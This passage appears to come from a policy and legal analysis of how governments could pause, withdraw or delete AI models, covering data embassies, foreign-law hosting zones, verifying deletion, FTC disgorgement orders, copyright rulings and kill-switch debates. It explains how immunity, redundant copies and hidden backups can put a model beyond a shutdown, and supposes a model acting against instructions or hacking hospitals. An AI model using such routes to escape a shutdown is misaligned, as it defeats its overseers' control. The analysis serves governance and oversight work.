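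The Luxembourg government nevertheless tells the public that such centers are sovereign territory of the country that owns the data. The agreement contains no such rule, and even an ordinary embassy remains part of the host state's territory. The room is still Luxembourg's territory, so Luxembourg presumably keeps any power over it that the agreement doesn't remove.

### The 2017 agreement, article by article

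Estonia rents the premises from Luxembourg. Articles 1 and 2 of the two countries' agreement define the premises as a space for hosting Estonian data, information systems and equipment, and require Luxembourg to provide them in full working condition and to give Estonia's authorized representative access.

**Article 3** makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg can't search or requisition them, and its courts can't seize them to secure or collect a debt. No official from its police, army, courts or administration may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in fires or other emergencies that "require immediate protective measures and could constitute a danger for safety". The 1961 convention has no such exception for embassies, but a 1963 convention has a similar one for consulates.

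Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against intrusion and damage as well as it protects itself. According to notes published by Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, this means meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licences immunity from every form of legal process, so a company that won a lawsuit against Estonia couldn't have the servers seized.

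Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores at its data embassy in Luxembourg as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict any of the premises' communications.

**Article 7** forbids using the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law.

Under Article 8, three arbitrators make a final decision on any dispute the two governments can't settle themselves. Each state has two months to appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a president from neither country. If the panel is incomplete after three months, either state can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing members.

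Article 10 lets either state end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If it can't identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can take them. This rule could matter if an invader installed its own officials in Tallinn.

The agreement gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could still question or prosecute a technician who worked in the room. Other rules of international law might protect an Estonian official.

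### What Estonia stored and who followed

Estonia planned to store ten priority databases in Luxembourg, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*. The data embassy has been in use since 2018. Some datasets could be real-time copies and others periodic backups, and the embassy can also run the most critical government services itself, according to e-Estonia (2020), the government's public information service.

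Few other countries have data embassies. Gartner, a market research firm, predicts that at least 15 percent of nations in volatile regions will have signed formal agreements by 2029, according to Davison (2026) in *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*. The table shows the status of the main schemes in 2026.

| Scheme | Status in 2026 | Open to private companies? | Could it hold an AI model? |
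|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | Operating since 2018 | No, it covers what Estonia stores | Probably, as an "information system" |
| Monaco in Luxembourg | Operating since 2021 | It holds a copy of Monaco's state cloud | AI is not part of its announced purpose |
| Bahrain's cloud law | In force since 2018 | Yes | Yes, as software or data |
| Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law | Draft | Yes | Yes |
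| India and the UAE | Exploring the idea | Undecided | Undecided |
| Singapore in GIFT City, India | Exploring the idea | Undecided | Undecided |
| G42's Digital Embassies | On offer to governments | G42 runs it, but governments are the customers | Yes, G42 designed it for AI |

Monaco signed its agreement with Luxembourg on July 15, 2021. The country covers about two square kilometers, too little space to put a second data center at a safe distance from the first. It keeps its copy in Bissen, Luxembourg.

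Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) protects content that foreign customers, including private companies, keep in Bahraini clouds. This content includes software, data and the results of customers' computations, so the decree would almost certainly cover model weights. The courts and authorities of the customer's own country have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. Bahrain's cabinet must first approve both the country and the data center. If it later withdraws either approval, the protection lasts another 120 days.

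In 2022 Bahrain granted Switzerland jurisdiction over such data by decree, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). The decree does not make the building inviolable or protect the machines.

Saudi Arabia opened a consultation on its draft on April 14, 2025, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) reported. The World Economic Forum describes three kinds of hub:

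- A private hub would operate exclusively under the guest country's laws.
- An extended hub would let an operator or its users host their work under the guest country's law.
- A virtual hub would be a shared environment in which foreign work came under a foreign state's legal authority.

According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, which does not set rules for AI despite its name. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that some analysts expected embassy status for foreign computers to help the kingdom obtain AI chips that US export controls had blocked.

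In January 2026 the leaders of India and the UAE agreed only to have officials explore "Digital Embassies" under "mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. Singapore's interest in GIFT City, a finance hub in Gujarat, is also at an early stage, Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reported in August.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced its own framework around the time of the Indian talks. Under it, governments would first agree whose law applies, and G42's Greenshield system would then control access, security and data handling for their AI work. The UAE has made the framework part of its offer in bilateral negotiations, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI*. In its announcement, G42 mentioned talks with partner countries but named none that had signed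 up.

### Could Luxembourg stop a model in the Estonian room?

Suppose Estonia installed a frontier model on its own servers in Luxembourg to help run public services. The agreement doesn't mention AI, but it would bar Luxembourg's police from entering the room outside an emergency, and from seizing the servers or the weights. Estonia could stop the model at any time, because it owns the machines and its representative has access. The agreement would also let Estonia have the weights erased.

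No article mentions electricity, so whether Luxembourg could legally cut the power has to be inferred. The ban on entry wouldn't apply, because officials could cut the power from outside. But a deliberate cut would probably violate the duty to provide premises in full working condition, and perhaps also the separate service agreement that the two governments signed in October 2017. Cutting the network connection would be a clearer violation, because Article 6 forbids any restriction on the center's communications.

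In either case Luxembourg would be breaking a promise, but it would be physically able to do so. Estonia's main remedy would be arbitration, and forming the panel alone could take more than three months. Luxembourg might also plead necessity, a narrow rule of customary international law that excuses a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A government that feared a model badly enough could therefore disconnect it and defend the decision later.

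It might also be hard to prove that the host state had acted. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that when a system hosted abroad goes down, people may struggle to tell a technical failure from a political act. It also says that legal guarantees of this kind may not hold under pressure.

### An emergency without a fire

Luxembourg would have a stronger legal position if the emergency exception in Article 3 covered dangerous software. The exception could be read that way, because it refers to "other emergencies" without limiting them to physical ones and doesn't require the danger to be inside the building. If the model were breaking into hospital computers in Luxembourg, people would be in immediate danger and switching off the servers would protect them.

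There are two good arguments against this reading. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase in light of the example next to it, which here is fire. Presuming consent also makes most sense when the owner would obviously want help. Estonia would want firefighters to save its servers, but it might want the model to keep running. The agreement doesn't settle whether Luxembourg could presume Estonia's consent after Estonia had expressly refused it.

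A model that could hack but was not doing so would present a much weaker case, because it would be hard to show that anyone needed to act immediately. Luxembourg would have time to contact Estonia's representative.

Even during a real emergency, the exception covers only entry to the room. The data would still be inviolable under Article 6, so Luxembourg's officials could perhaps pause the model by switching off the machines, but they probably couldn't copy or erase the weights.

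Article 7 would help Luxembourg if Estonia misused the room. A model that answered Estonian citizens' questions about their pensions would fit the agreement's purpose, but one that served paying customers around the world might not. The agreement doesn't make the immunity depend on proper use, however, so Luxembourg would have to go to arbitration or give 24 months' notice to end the agreement. It would have to return the weights to Estonia when the agreement ended.

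### Whether a company's weights could be state archives

Article 6 covers data and systems "stored by the Republic of Estonia", so protection seems to depend on who stores the weights, not who created or owns them. If Estonia licensed a model from a company and installed it on its own servers, the weights would probably count as Estonian archives. The company might then struggle to recover them after a contract dispute, because a Luxembourg court couldn't have them seized.

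If Estonia instead let the company put its own servers in the room, neither the servers nor the weights would have immunity of their own. Article 5 covers only equipment that belongs to Estonia, and the company, not Estonia, would be storing the weights. But Luxembourg's police still couldn't enter without approval, because Article 3 protects the whole room. Luxembourg could object that the premises are meant for Estonian data, but the company might benefit from Estonia's immunity until the two governments resolved the matter.

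### What the developer's home state could still do

The agreement binds only Estonia and Luxembourg, but other countries may have their own duties toward the data center. Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, examines these duties under diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). The duties concern physical and cyber interference with the center. An order from the US government to a company in California differs because no American official would need to touch the center.

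If the model in the Luxembourg room came from an American developer that could still log in, the US government could order the developer to stop it remotely, and Luxembourg would not have broken its promise to Estonia. If only Estonia could log in, the US government would instead have to persuade Estonia to stop the model.

The Tony Blair Institute reaches a similar conclusion about "digital embassies", its name for data embassies that may also run live services or AI. It warns that a host state's guarantees may not protect a government against embargoes or a provider that withdraws access. An article in Internet Policy Review asks whether data embassies are "sovereignty washing". It notes that American companies such as Microsoft and Dell EMC helped with Estonia's data embassy project, and that Saudi Arabia's plans rely on Nvidia, Google and Oracle.

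For shutdowns, this criticism applies most strongly when a foreign company runs the cloud rather than just selling the hardware. G42's framework uses Microsoft's cloud for some of its work, so a US order to Microsoft might affect a government that thought its model was under its own law.

### Three ways to keep a model abroad

A model in a foreign country could be in a data embassy, in a zone where foreign law applies, or in an ordinary leased data center. Immunity moves the lawful power to stop a copy from the host state to the sending state, whose data embassy it is. The developer's home state keeps the same power over the company as before.

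The table compares three cases. In the data embassy, Estonia runs a model it owns. In the foreign-law zone, an American developer's Swiss subsidiary rents space in an approved Bahraini cloud. In the ordinary lease, an American developer rents machines in Ireland.

| | Estonia's own model in Luxembourg | Swiss subsidiary's model in Bahrain | American developer's model in Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
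| Can the host state enter and seize the machines? | No, though it might enter in an emergency | Possibly, because only the content has protection | Yes, if its own law allows |
| Who gains authority from the arrangement? | Estonia, as the sending state | Switzerland, over the weights | Nobody |
| What can the developer's home state do? | Estonia is also the home state | The United States can order the parent company to stop the model | The United States can order the developer to stop the model |
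| How soon can the host state end the protection? | 24 months after giving notice | 120 days after removing Switzerland from its list | There is none to end |

Daniel Nieto, an analyst at Gartner, told Allan that backups held in a foreign cloud under an ordinary lease remain "entirely subject to the host nation's courts, laws and warrants". A contract with the data center's owner can't change that, because the owner has no power to exempt a customer from the law.

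The Bahraini case is the least certain. Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs lists the orders a foreign authority can give about customers' content as "including" access, disclosure and preservation. These are only examples, so a Swiss order to stop the model might also qualify. However, Bahrain must help enforce a foreign order only if it is final and can no longer be appealed, so it would not have to help enforce most urgent shutdown orders. Bahrain might also close the building under its own safety laws, since the decree gives Switzerland authority over the content but not the premises.

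Using a Swiss subsidiary would do little to prevent a US-ordered shutdown, because the American parent's engineers could still stop the model. To escape US authority, the subsidiary would need its own staff and passwords, and managers willing to refuse the parent's instructions.

In the six-copy example, the choice of which state receives immunity affects who could stop the copy in the United Arab Emirates. Without immunity, the UAE could stop it on its own. If the UAE granted Estonian-style immunity to an Indian data embassy holding the copy, India would gain that power, and the United States could still act through the developer as long as the developer could log in. If the UAE granted the immunity to the United States instead, only the US government could lawfully stop the copy, except perhaps in an emergency.

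## What it takes to carry out a pause, a withdrawal or a deletion

A government with undisputed authority over a copy still needs somebody to switch off the machines or erase the files, and then has to check whether they did. The table lists the main steps, with rough time estimates, for a closed-weight model whose developer cooperates.

| Step | What it achieves | Who must act | Likely time | How officials can check |
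|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke customers' access | Withdrawal | The developer, and any cloud company that manages its own version | Hours | Try to use the service |
| Stop inference at every host | Pause | Whoever runs each copy | Hours to days | Inspect the machines and their logs |
| Cut the power | Pause at one site | The site's owner, the grid company or police | Minutes, once people are in place | Visit the site or read its electricity meter |
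| Erase files and backups | Deletion | Everyone who stores a copy | Days to months | Compare the company's records with what inspectors find |
| Destroy encryption keys | Deletion of encrypted copies | Whoever holds the keys | Minutes to a month | Examine the key records and question staff |

### Closing the service

Withdrawing a model mostly means changing settings. The developer turns the model off on its own platform, and a cloud company that manages its own version, as Google does with Claude, turns that version off. Anthropic finished a withdrawal within hours in June 2026 because it cut off everyone. A withdrawal limited to one group takes longer if the developer must first work out which customers belong to that group.

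California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires a developer to revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Perez considers this the closest American AI law comes to stopping a system, though the system keeps running for every other licensee.

Officials can check a withdrawal remotely by opening an account with each seller and sending requests to the model. Any answer from the model proves that the withdrawal is incomplete. If every request fails, the public can't use the model, but the developer may still be running it for its own staff or private customers.

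### Stopping inference at every host

To pause a model, whoever runs each copy has to shut down the program that loads the weights and answers requests. The developer's engineers can do this remotely for the copies they manage. Cloud companies and agencies that run their own copies need separate instructions, and if one of them fails to act, its copy keeps working.

Someone also has to deal with unfinished work. Many customers use a model through an agent, a program that lets the model send emails, place orders or change files. That program often runs on the customer's machines or in a cloud the customer rents. Perez points out that if only the model's servers stop, the program keeps running with the instructions it has already received. Stopping the model or the program also doesn't undo payments already made or messages already sent.

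An order should specify whether tasks in progress may finish. The US aviation regulator did this when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, letting planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

If nobody inside will cooperate, officials can cut the power. Perez warns that this may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need. None of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed covers the power supply, the chips or the servers, so a government would have to rely on a more general law, such as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act.

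Outsiders can easily miss a pause in training. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February and frozen some of its training environments in April. It had announced neither delay at the time. Both were voluntary, but if the public couldn't detect them, it also couldn't have detected a failure to pause.

Inspectors inside a data center could see which programs were running. An electricity meter would also help, because a site that draws almost no power can't be running thousands of chips. A high reading would be ambiguous, because the machines might be running a different model.

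Officials would also need to define what has to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on its scale. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

Restarting a paused system also needs rules. The US aviation regulator lifted its ban on the 737 MAX in November 2020, after specifying the repairs every plane needed before it could fly again. Perez found no comparable rules for AI systems.

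### Erasing the files and the keys

A deletion starts with a pause, because engineers can save the weights to a new file from any copy of the model that is still running. They then switch off automatic backups and erase the finished weights, the checkpoints and any specially trained versions. Every cloud company, evaluator and agency that holds a copy has to do the same.

An ordinary delete command usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where the file is, and the data stays on the drive until something overwrites it. To destroy the data, engineers can overwrite it, use an erase function built into the drive, or shred the drive. Overwriting a 2-terabyte copy at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes.

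Backups can take far longer. Google Cloud warns its customers that data they delete may remain in its backup systems for around six months.

Destroying the encryption keys avoids this wait, even for copies abroad like the drive in Norway in the six-copy example. It works only if nobody has stored the weights unencrypted or kept a spare key. Amazon's key-management service waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key, in case the customer changes their mind. The key doesn't work in the meantime, so the immediate effect is a pause.

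### Why nobody can prove that the last copy is gone

Officials can test whether a public service has closed by trying to reach it, but they have no similar test for an idle copy of the weights. To prove that a deletion was complete, they would have to rule out a copy on every storage device in the world.

Searching more of a company's drives helps less with finding a deliberately hidden copy of the weights than a forgotten one. If inspectors examined 95 percent of the drives, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding a forgotten copy that was equally likely to be on any of them. But someone hiding a copy would keep it on a drive the inspectors were unlikely to examine, perhaps one missing from the company's list.

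Inspectors can still collect evidence. Access records may show who copied the files and when, and employees can testify under oath. Inspectors can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and search other machines for a file that matches. Further training changes the fingerprint, however, and Perez notes that it can make a derived model hard to recognize. He thinks an agency that supervises a company continuously could learn to verify deletions, but that a court issuing a single order may lack the access and expertise.

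### When the FTC ordered companies to destroy models

American regulators have relied on the company's word and the threat of punishment for lying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained several orders of this kind, a remedy that commentators call algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, trained a face-recognition model on users' photos without proper consent. In May 2021 the FTC gave the company 90 days to delete the face data and any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from that data. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

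WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a similar case in March 2022. Their weight-loss app had collected children's data without parental permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms they had built with the data.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. A February 2024 order gave it 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete theirs, and it couldn't use face recognition in its stores for five years. Like Everalbum, it had to confirm the deletions in a sworn statement.

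Applied to a frontier model, the phrase "in whole or in part" would cover all the weights even if the developer had obtained only a small share of the training data unlawfully. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, but a developer that stood to lose its main product would probably fight in court. The FTC would also have to show that the company had broken a law the agency enforces, such as a privacy law, and couldn't have a model destroyed merely because it was dangerous.

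### Whether the weights contain a copy of someone's work

Copyright law might lead to a deletion if the weights count as a copy of a protected work. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about this within a week of each other.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought the Munich case. In November 2025 the city's regional court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this was reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data, but not the training itself. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), judges can establish memorization by comparing the original work with the model's output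 from a simple prompt.

Munich Regional Court I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on "any infrastructure located in Germany", according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. If the models contain the lyrics, keeping them on a German server means storing the lyrics there. OpenAI could presumably comply by moving those copies abroad or replacing them with models that hadn't memorized the songs. The order doesn't require OpenAI to erase anything in Texas. OpenAI's appeal is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

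The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in Britain. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the judge said Getty might be able to sue "in the jurisdiction where the Model was in fact trained". The law firm Paul, Weiss says this was probably the United States.

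Getty also argued that bringing the finished model into Britain was like importing a pirated article. The High Court judge in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) accepted that an article can be intangible and that a download can be an import. But according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, she ruled that the model wasn't an "infringing copy", because it doesn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never has. On that reasoning, a developer could keep a model's weights in Britain even if training it abroad had infringed copyright.

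The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty and Stability had agreed that the weights contain no visual information from the training images, so the British judge didn't have to decide what a model stores when users can get a work back out of it. The Munich judges saw both the lyrics and the matching output. A British court might well reach a different result for a language model that reproduces lyrics.

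The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American AI music company. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The court found that the model had memorized songs, and compared this to how an MP3 file stores compressed music. It also held that it could rule on copying Suno did in the United States during training. It applied American law to that copying and spent 30 pages on fair use, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Training abroad therefore doesn't necessarily protect a developer from a German lawsuit, although GEMA might need an American court's help to enforce a judgment in the United States.

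The London ruling may not last either. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

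Both countries' copyright laws let courts order the destruction of infringing copies, though German law makes an exception where this would be disproportionate. A songwriter or photographer who proved that a model's weights are an infringing copy could therefore ask a court to have the weights destroyed. Judges might hesitate to order the destruction of an entire model over a few songs, and might have trouble enforcing an order against copies in other countries.

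### Duties and promises to keep the weights

The law may require someone to keep a model that an official wants erased. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Civil courts can also order companies to preserve evidence. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them for their copyright case. If a model had caused a disaster, its weights would be evidence too, since investigators might need to run it again to learn what went wrong.

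Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act is the only American proposal that would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order. Under the bill in the U.S. House, a company that corrected a minor violation within 30 days of discovering it wouldn't have broken the law. Nonpublic information that companies gave the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never learn how thoroughly officials had checked a shutdown.

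In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Retired Claude models are therefore still in storage, and an inventory of copies should include them. A lawful deletion order would presumably override this commitment, but the commitment would give Anthropic a reason to contest the order.

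A court could order a model deleted and still preserve it as evidence during an investigation. It might order the developer to give one encrypted copy to a neutral custodian, erase the others, and destroy the last decryption key once the investigation was over. Until that key was destroyed, the model would only be paused.

### Who stops harmful AI systems in practice

Perez's study of past incidents found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. It is also the best available evidence on who stops AI systems and what is missing when nobody does. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified them separately under rules Perez set in advance, and he excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

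Of the 241 stops he found, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, while platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. The remaining 32 were triggered by an automatic mechanism inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means and the authority to stop the system but didn't use them. In the other 632, people lacked either the legal or institutional authority to stop the system or the technology to do it.

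| Type of harm | Authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Authority was missing in four out of five of these cases. That figure depends heavily on Perez's rule of counting harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps. He acknowledges that someone who gave more weight to the technical difficulty of screening such content would classify many of these harms differently.

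The classifications were also uncertain. The two models' answers matched in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases in which the answers matched and changed five. The database leaves out unreported incidents, and incidents are less likely to be reported when a stop prevents harm. A withdrawal after the harm was over didn't count as a stop, so the 80 percent of incidents classified as having no stop include some in which someone eventually acted. For example, one shopping mall took its security robots out of service a few days after one hit a child.

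There is little evidence on frontier models. Something was missing in 35 cases involving autonomous systems, and in 30 of them it was the technology. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Most of the other incidents concerned a particular product or piece of content, so they show little about whether a developer could shut down a model at every site that runs it.

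Perez's survey of laws and standards has a similar limit, because it covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven of these have binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older South Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The survey excludes export controls, which took Fable 5 offline, so it understates what governments can do with more general laws.

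### Open-weight releases and stolen files

An order to the developer has no effect on copies the developer doesn't control. For open-weight models, Maldonado concludes that the best time to intervene is before publication, and that any required evaluations should happen then. She thinks models from outside the United States may require sanctions or other international remedies.

A government can still make an open-weight model harder to get after its weights are published. It could order a site such as Hugging Face to remove the files, which would stop new downloads from that site but not from others. None of the instruments in Perez's survey is directed at the sites that distribute models. China's 2026 rules on companion chatbots come close by requiring app stores to remove apps that break them, but people can also reach a model without an app.

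A removal law for weights might work like the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without the person's consent, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Hosting sites could find identical copies of a weight file by comparing fingerprints, but they would need other methods to recognize modified versions.

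Governments have more influence over large-scale use because it depends on big data centers. If a country banned its cloud companies from running the model, people with their own servers could still use it, and everyone else would have to rely on a foreign service.

Stolen weights are harder to deal with because the thief is unlikely to advertise them. English courts have used injunctions against similar problems. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown*, the High Court prohibited unidentified people from distributing intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. In *PJS v. News Group Newspapers*, the Supreme Court kept a privacy injunction in force after the information had appeared abroad and online, because further publication would cause further harm. A developer could seek a similar order over stolen weights and send it to hosting sites and cloud companies. They would probably obey it, but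 a foreign intelligence agency that had the weights would not.

Theft of the weights also weakens the case for deleting them. Erasing the developer's copies would leave the thief's untouched, and the developer could no longer use the weights to find out what the stolen model can do or to test defenses against it.

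## Keeping a system running and keeping it possible to stop

Every extra copy of a model makes a shutdown harder to complete. Operators still keep several, because a service with only one copy stops whenever the data center holding it goes offline. The attacks on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 and in Ukraine in 2022 show how much extra copies can protect a service, and when they fail to protect it.

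### What the drones did to Amazon's Gulf regions

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones". According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometers apart, so that if one fails, the others can take over.

On March 1, 2026, objects struck a data center in one of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department cut off the building's power, including its generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to the incident log of its cloud division, AWS (2026). Amazon's main storage service, designed to survive the loss of one zone, kept working normally. About 17 hours later a second zone lost power, and many requests to store or fetch data began to fail.

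Two Iranian drones hit Amazon buildings in the UAE, and another came down close enough to a building in Bahrain to damage it. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), three large Emirati banks and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan reported outages, and the ride-hailing app Careem went down. The news site EnterpriseAM got back online by moving to another Amazon cloud region and restoring its missing data by hand. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies couldn't do the same because data-residency rules barred them from moving their data abroad.

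Two days after the first strike, the disruption still looked limited. In April, damage to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

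The log of affected services lists Bedrock, through which Amazon rents out AI models, but doesn't list the models that ran there. A frontier developer would have had other copies of its models, but a company that had trained its own version of a model and stored it only in Bahrain would have lost it. The drones could therefore have deleted a model even though nobody had ordered its deletion.

### How Ukraine moved its records abroad

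Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed this a week before the Russian invasion. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* says that Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion to discuss bringing in rugged storage devices, and that the first ones arrived via Kraków that weekend. The Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine enhances its cybersecurity under the martial law* describes a later law that let state bodies run public registers on cloud servers abroad.

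By the fourth month of the war in Ukraine, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes of data for 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. That is as much as 5,000 copies of a one-trillion-parameter model. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications in under 45 days.

Amazon was describing its own work, but the threat was real. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* reports that Russia aimed an early cruise missile at the government's data center. GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country* cites a deputy minister's figure of about 150 registries that Ukraine had moved or copied abroad, or was negotiating to move or copy.

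Storing data far away protects it from missiles, but not from someone with the right passwords. In December 2024, hackers knocked out Ukraine's state registers. The pro-Russian group XakNet claimed to have deleted both the main databases and the backups in Poland, The Record reported. Ukraine restored the registers, and its justice minister said no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. Either XakNet lied or it missed a copy, and an official trying to delete every copy of a model could also miss one.

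### The arithmetic of adding sites

Suppose each site in the six-copy example is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six are down at once is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. Now suppose each site has a 95 percent chance of stopping when ordered to, again independently. The chance that all six stop is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent.

| Sites | Time per year with every site down | Chance that every site obeys a stop order |
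|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 days | 95% |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 90% |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 86% |
| 6 | 0.00003 seconds | 74% |
| 20 | Effectively none | 36% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. Almost all the protection against downtime comes from the first two or three sites. Going from three to six cuts downtime by about half a minute a year and lowers the chance of a complete stop by 12 percentage points. Operators also add sites for reasons such as faster answers and more capacity. They need spare capacity too, since one surviving site may not be able to handle all the traffic.

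How much a 74 percent chance should worry officials depends on why they want the shutdown. On average, 5.7 of the six sites would stop, which might be enough to limit misuse by customers. If the model itself was acting against instructions, or officials wanted it deleted, a single remaining copy could defeat the purpose of the shutdown.

Failures in different zones often share a cause. If three zones each failed independently 1 percent of the time, two or more would be down together for less than three hours a year. The war disrupted two of the UAE's three zones within a day, and AWS still hadn't restored the region in September. Sites in Ireland and Japan would protect a service against a Gulf war much better than three sites near Abu Dhabi, but they would also add host states, each of which might refuse to cooperate with a shutdown.

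Shutdowns of different copies can also depend on the same party obeying. If one developer holds the keys to all six copies and its commands always get through, all six stop whenever the developer obeys, and the chance returns to 95 percent. In the six-copy example, the chance would be about 90 percent, because the developer can't connect to the classified copy, so the agency that holds it must also obey.

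Central control also makes the worst outcomes more likely. If six independent operators each ignore an order 5 percent of the time, the chance that nothing stops is about one in 64 million. With a single developer it is 5 percent. Suppose also that each keyholder has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly stopping its copy because of a mistake, a hacker or political pressure. Six independent keyholders would almost never all stop their copies in the same year, but a single keyholder in control of every copy would wrongly shut down the whole service about once a century.

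### Who should be able to stop a model

Campaigners for a guaranteed stop worry most about cases where nobody obeys a shutdown order. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the advocacy group's work with Alex Sobel on his proposal for last-resort powers over British data centers. Lord Clement-Jones called his version a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Both versions would require regular drills, which might reveal that a site can't shut down before an emergency occurs there.

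The British government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September 2026. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarizes a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on withdrawal, because attackers abroad could keep using the model against British targets. It is much weaker if the copy doing the damage is in a British data center. Campaigners can also reply that if every country used the same excuse, nobody would build the means to stop a dangerous model.

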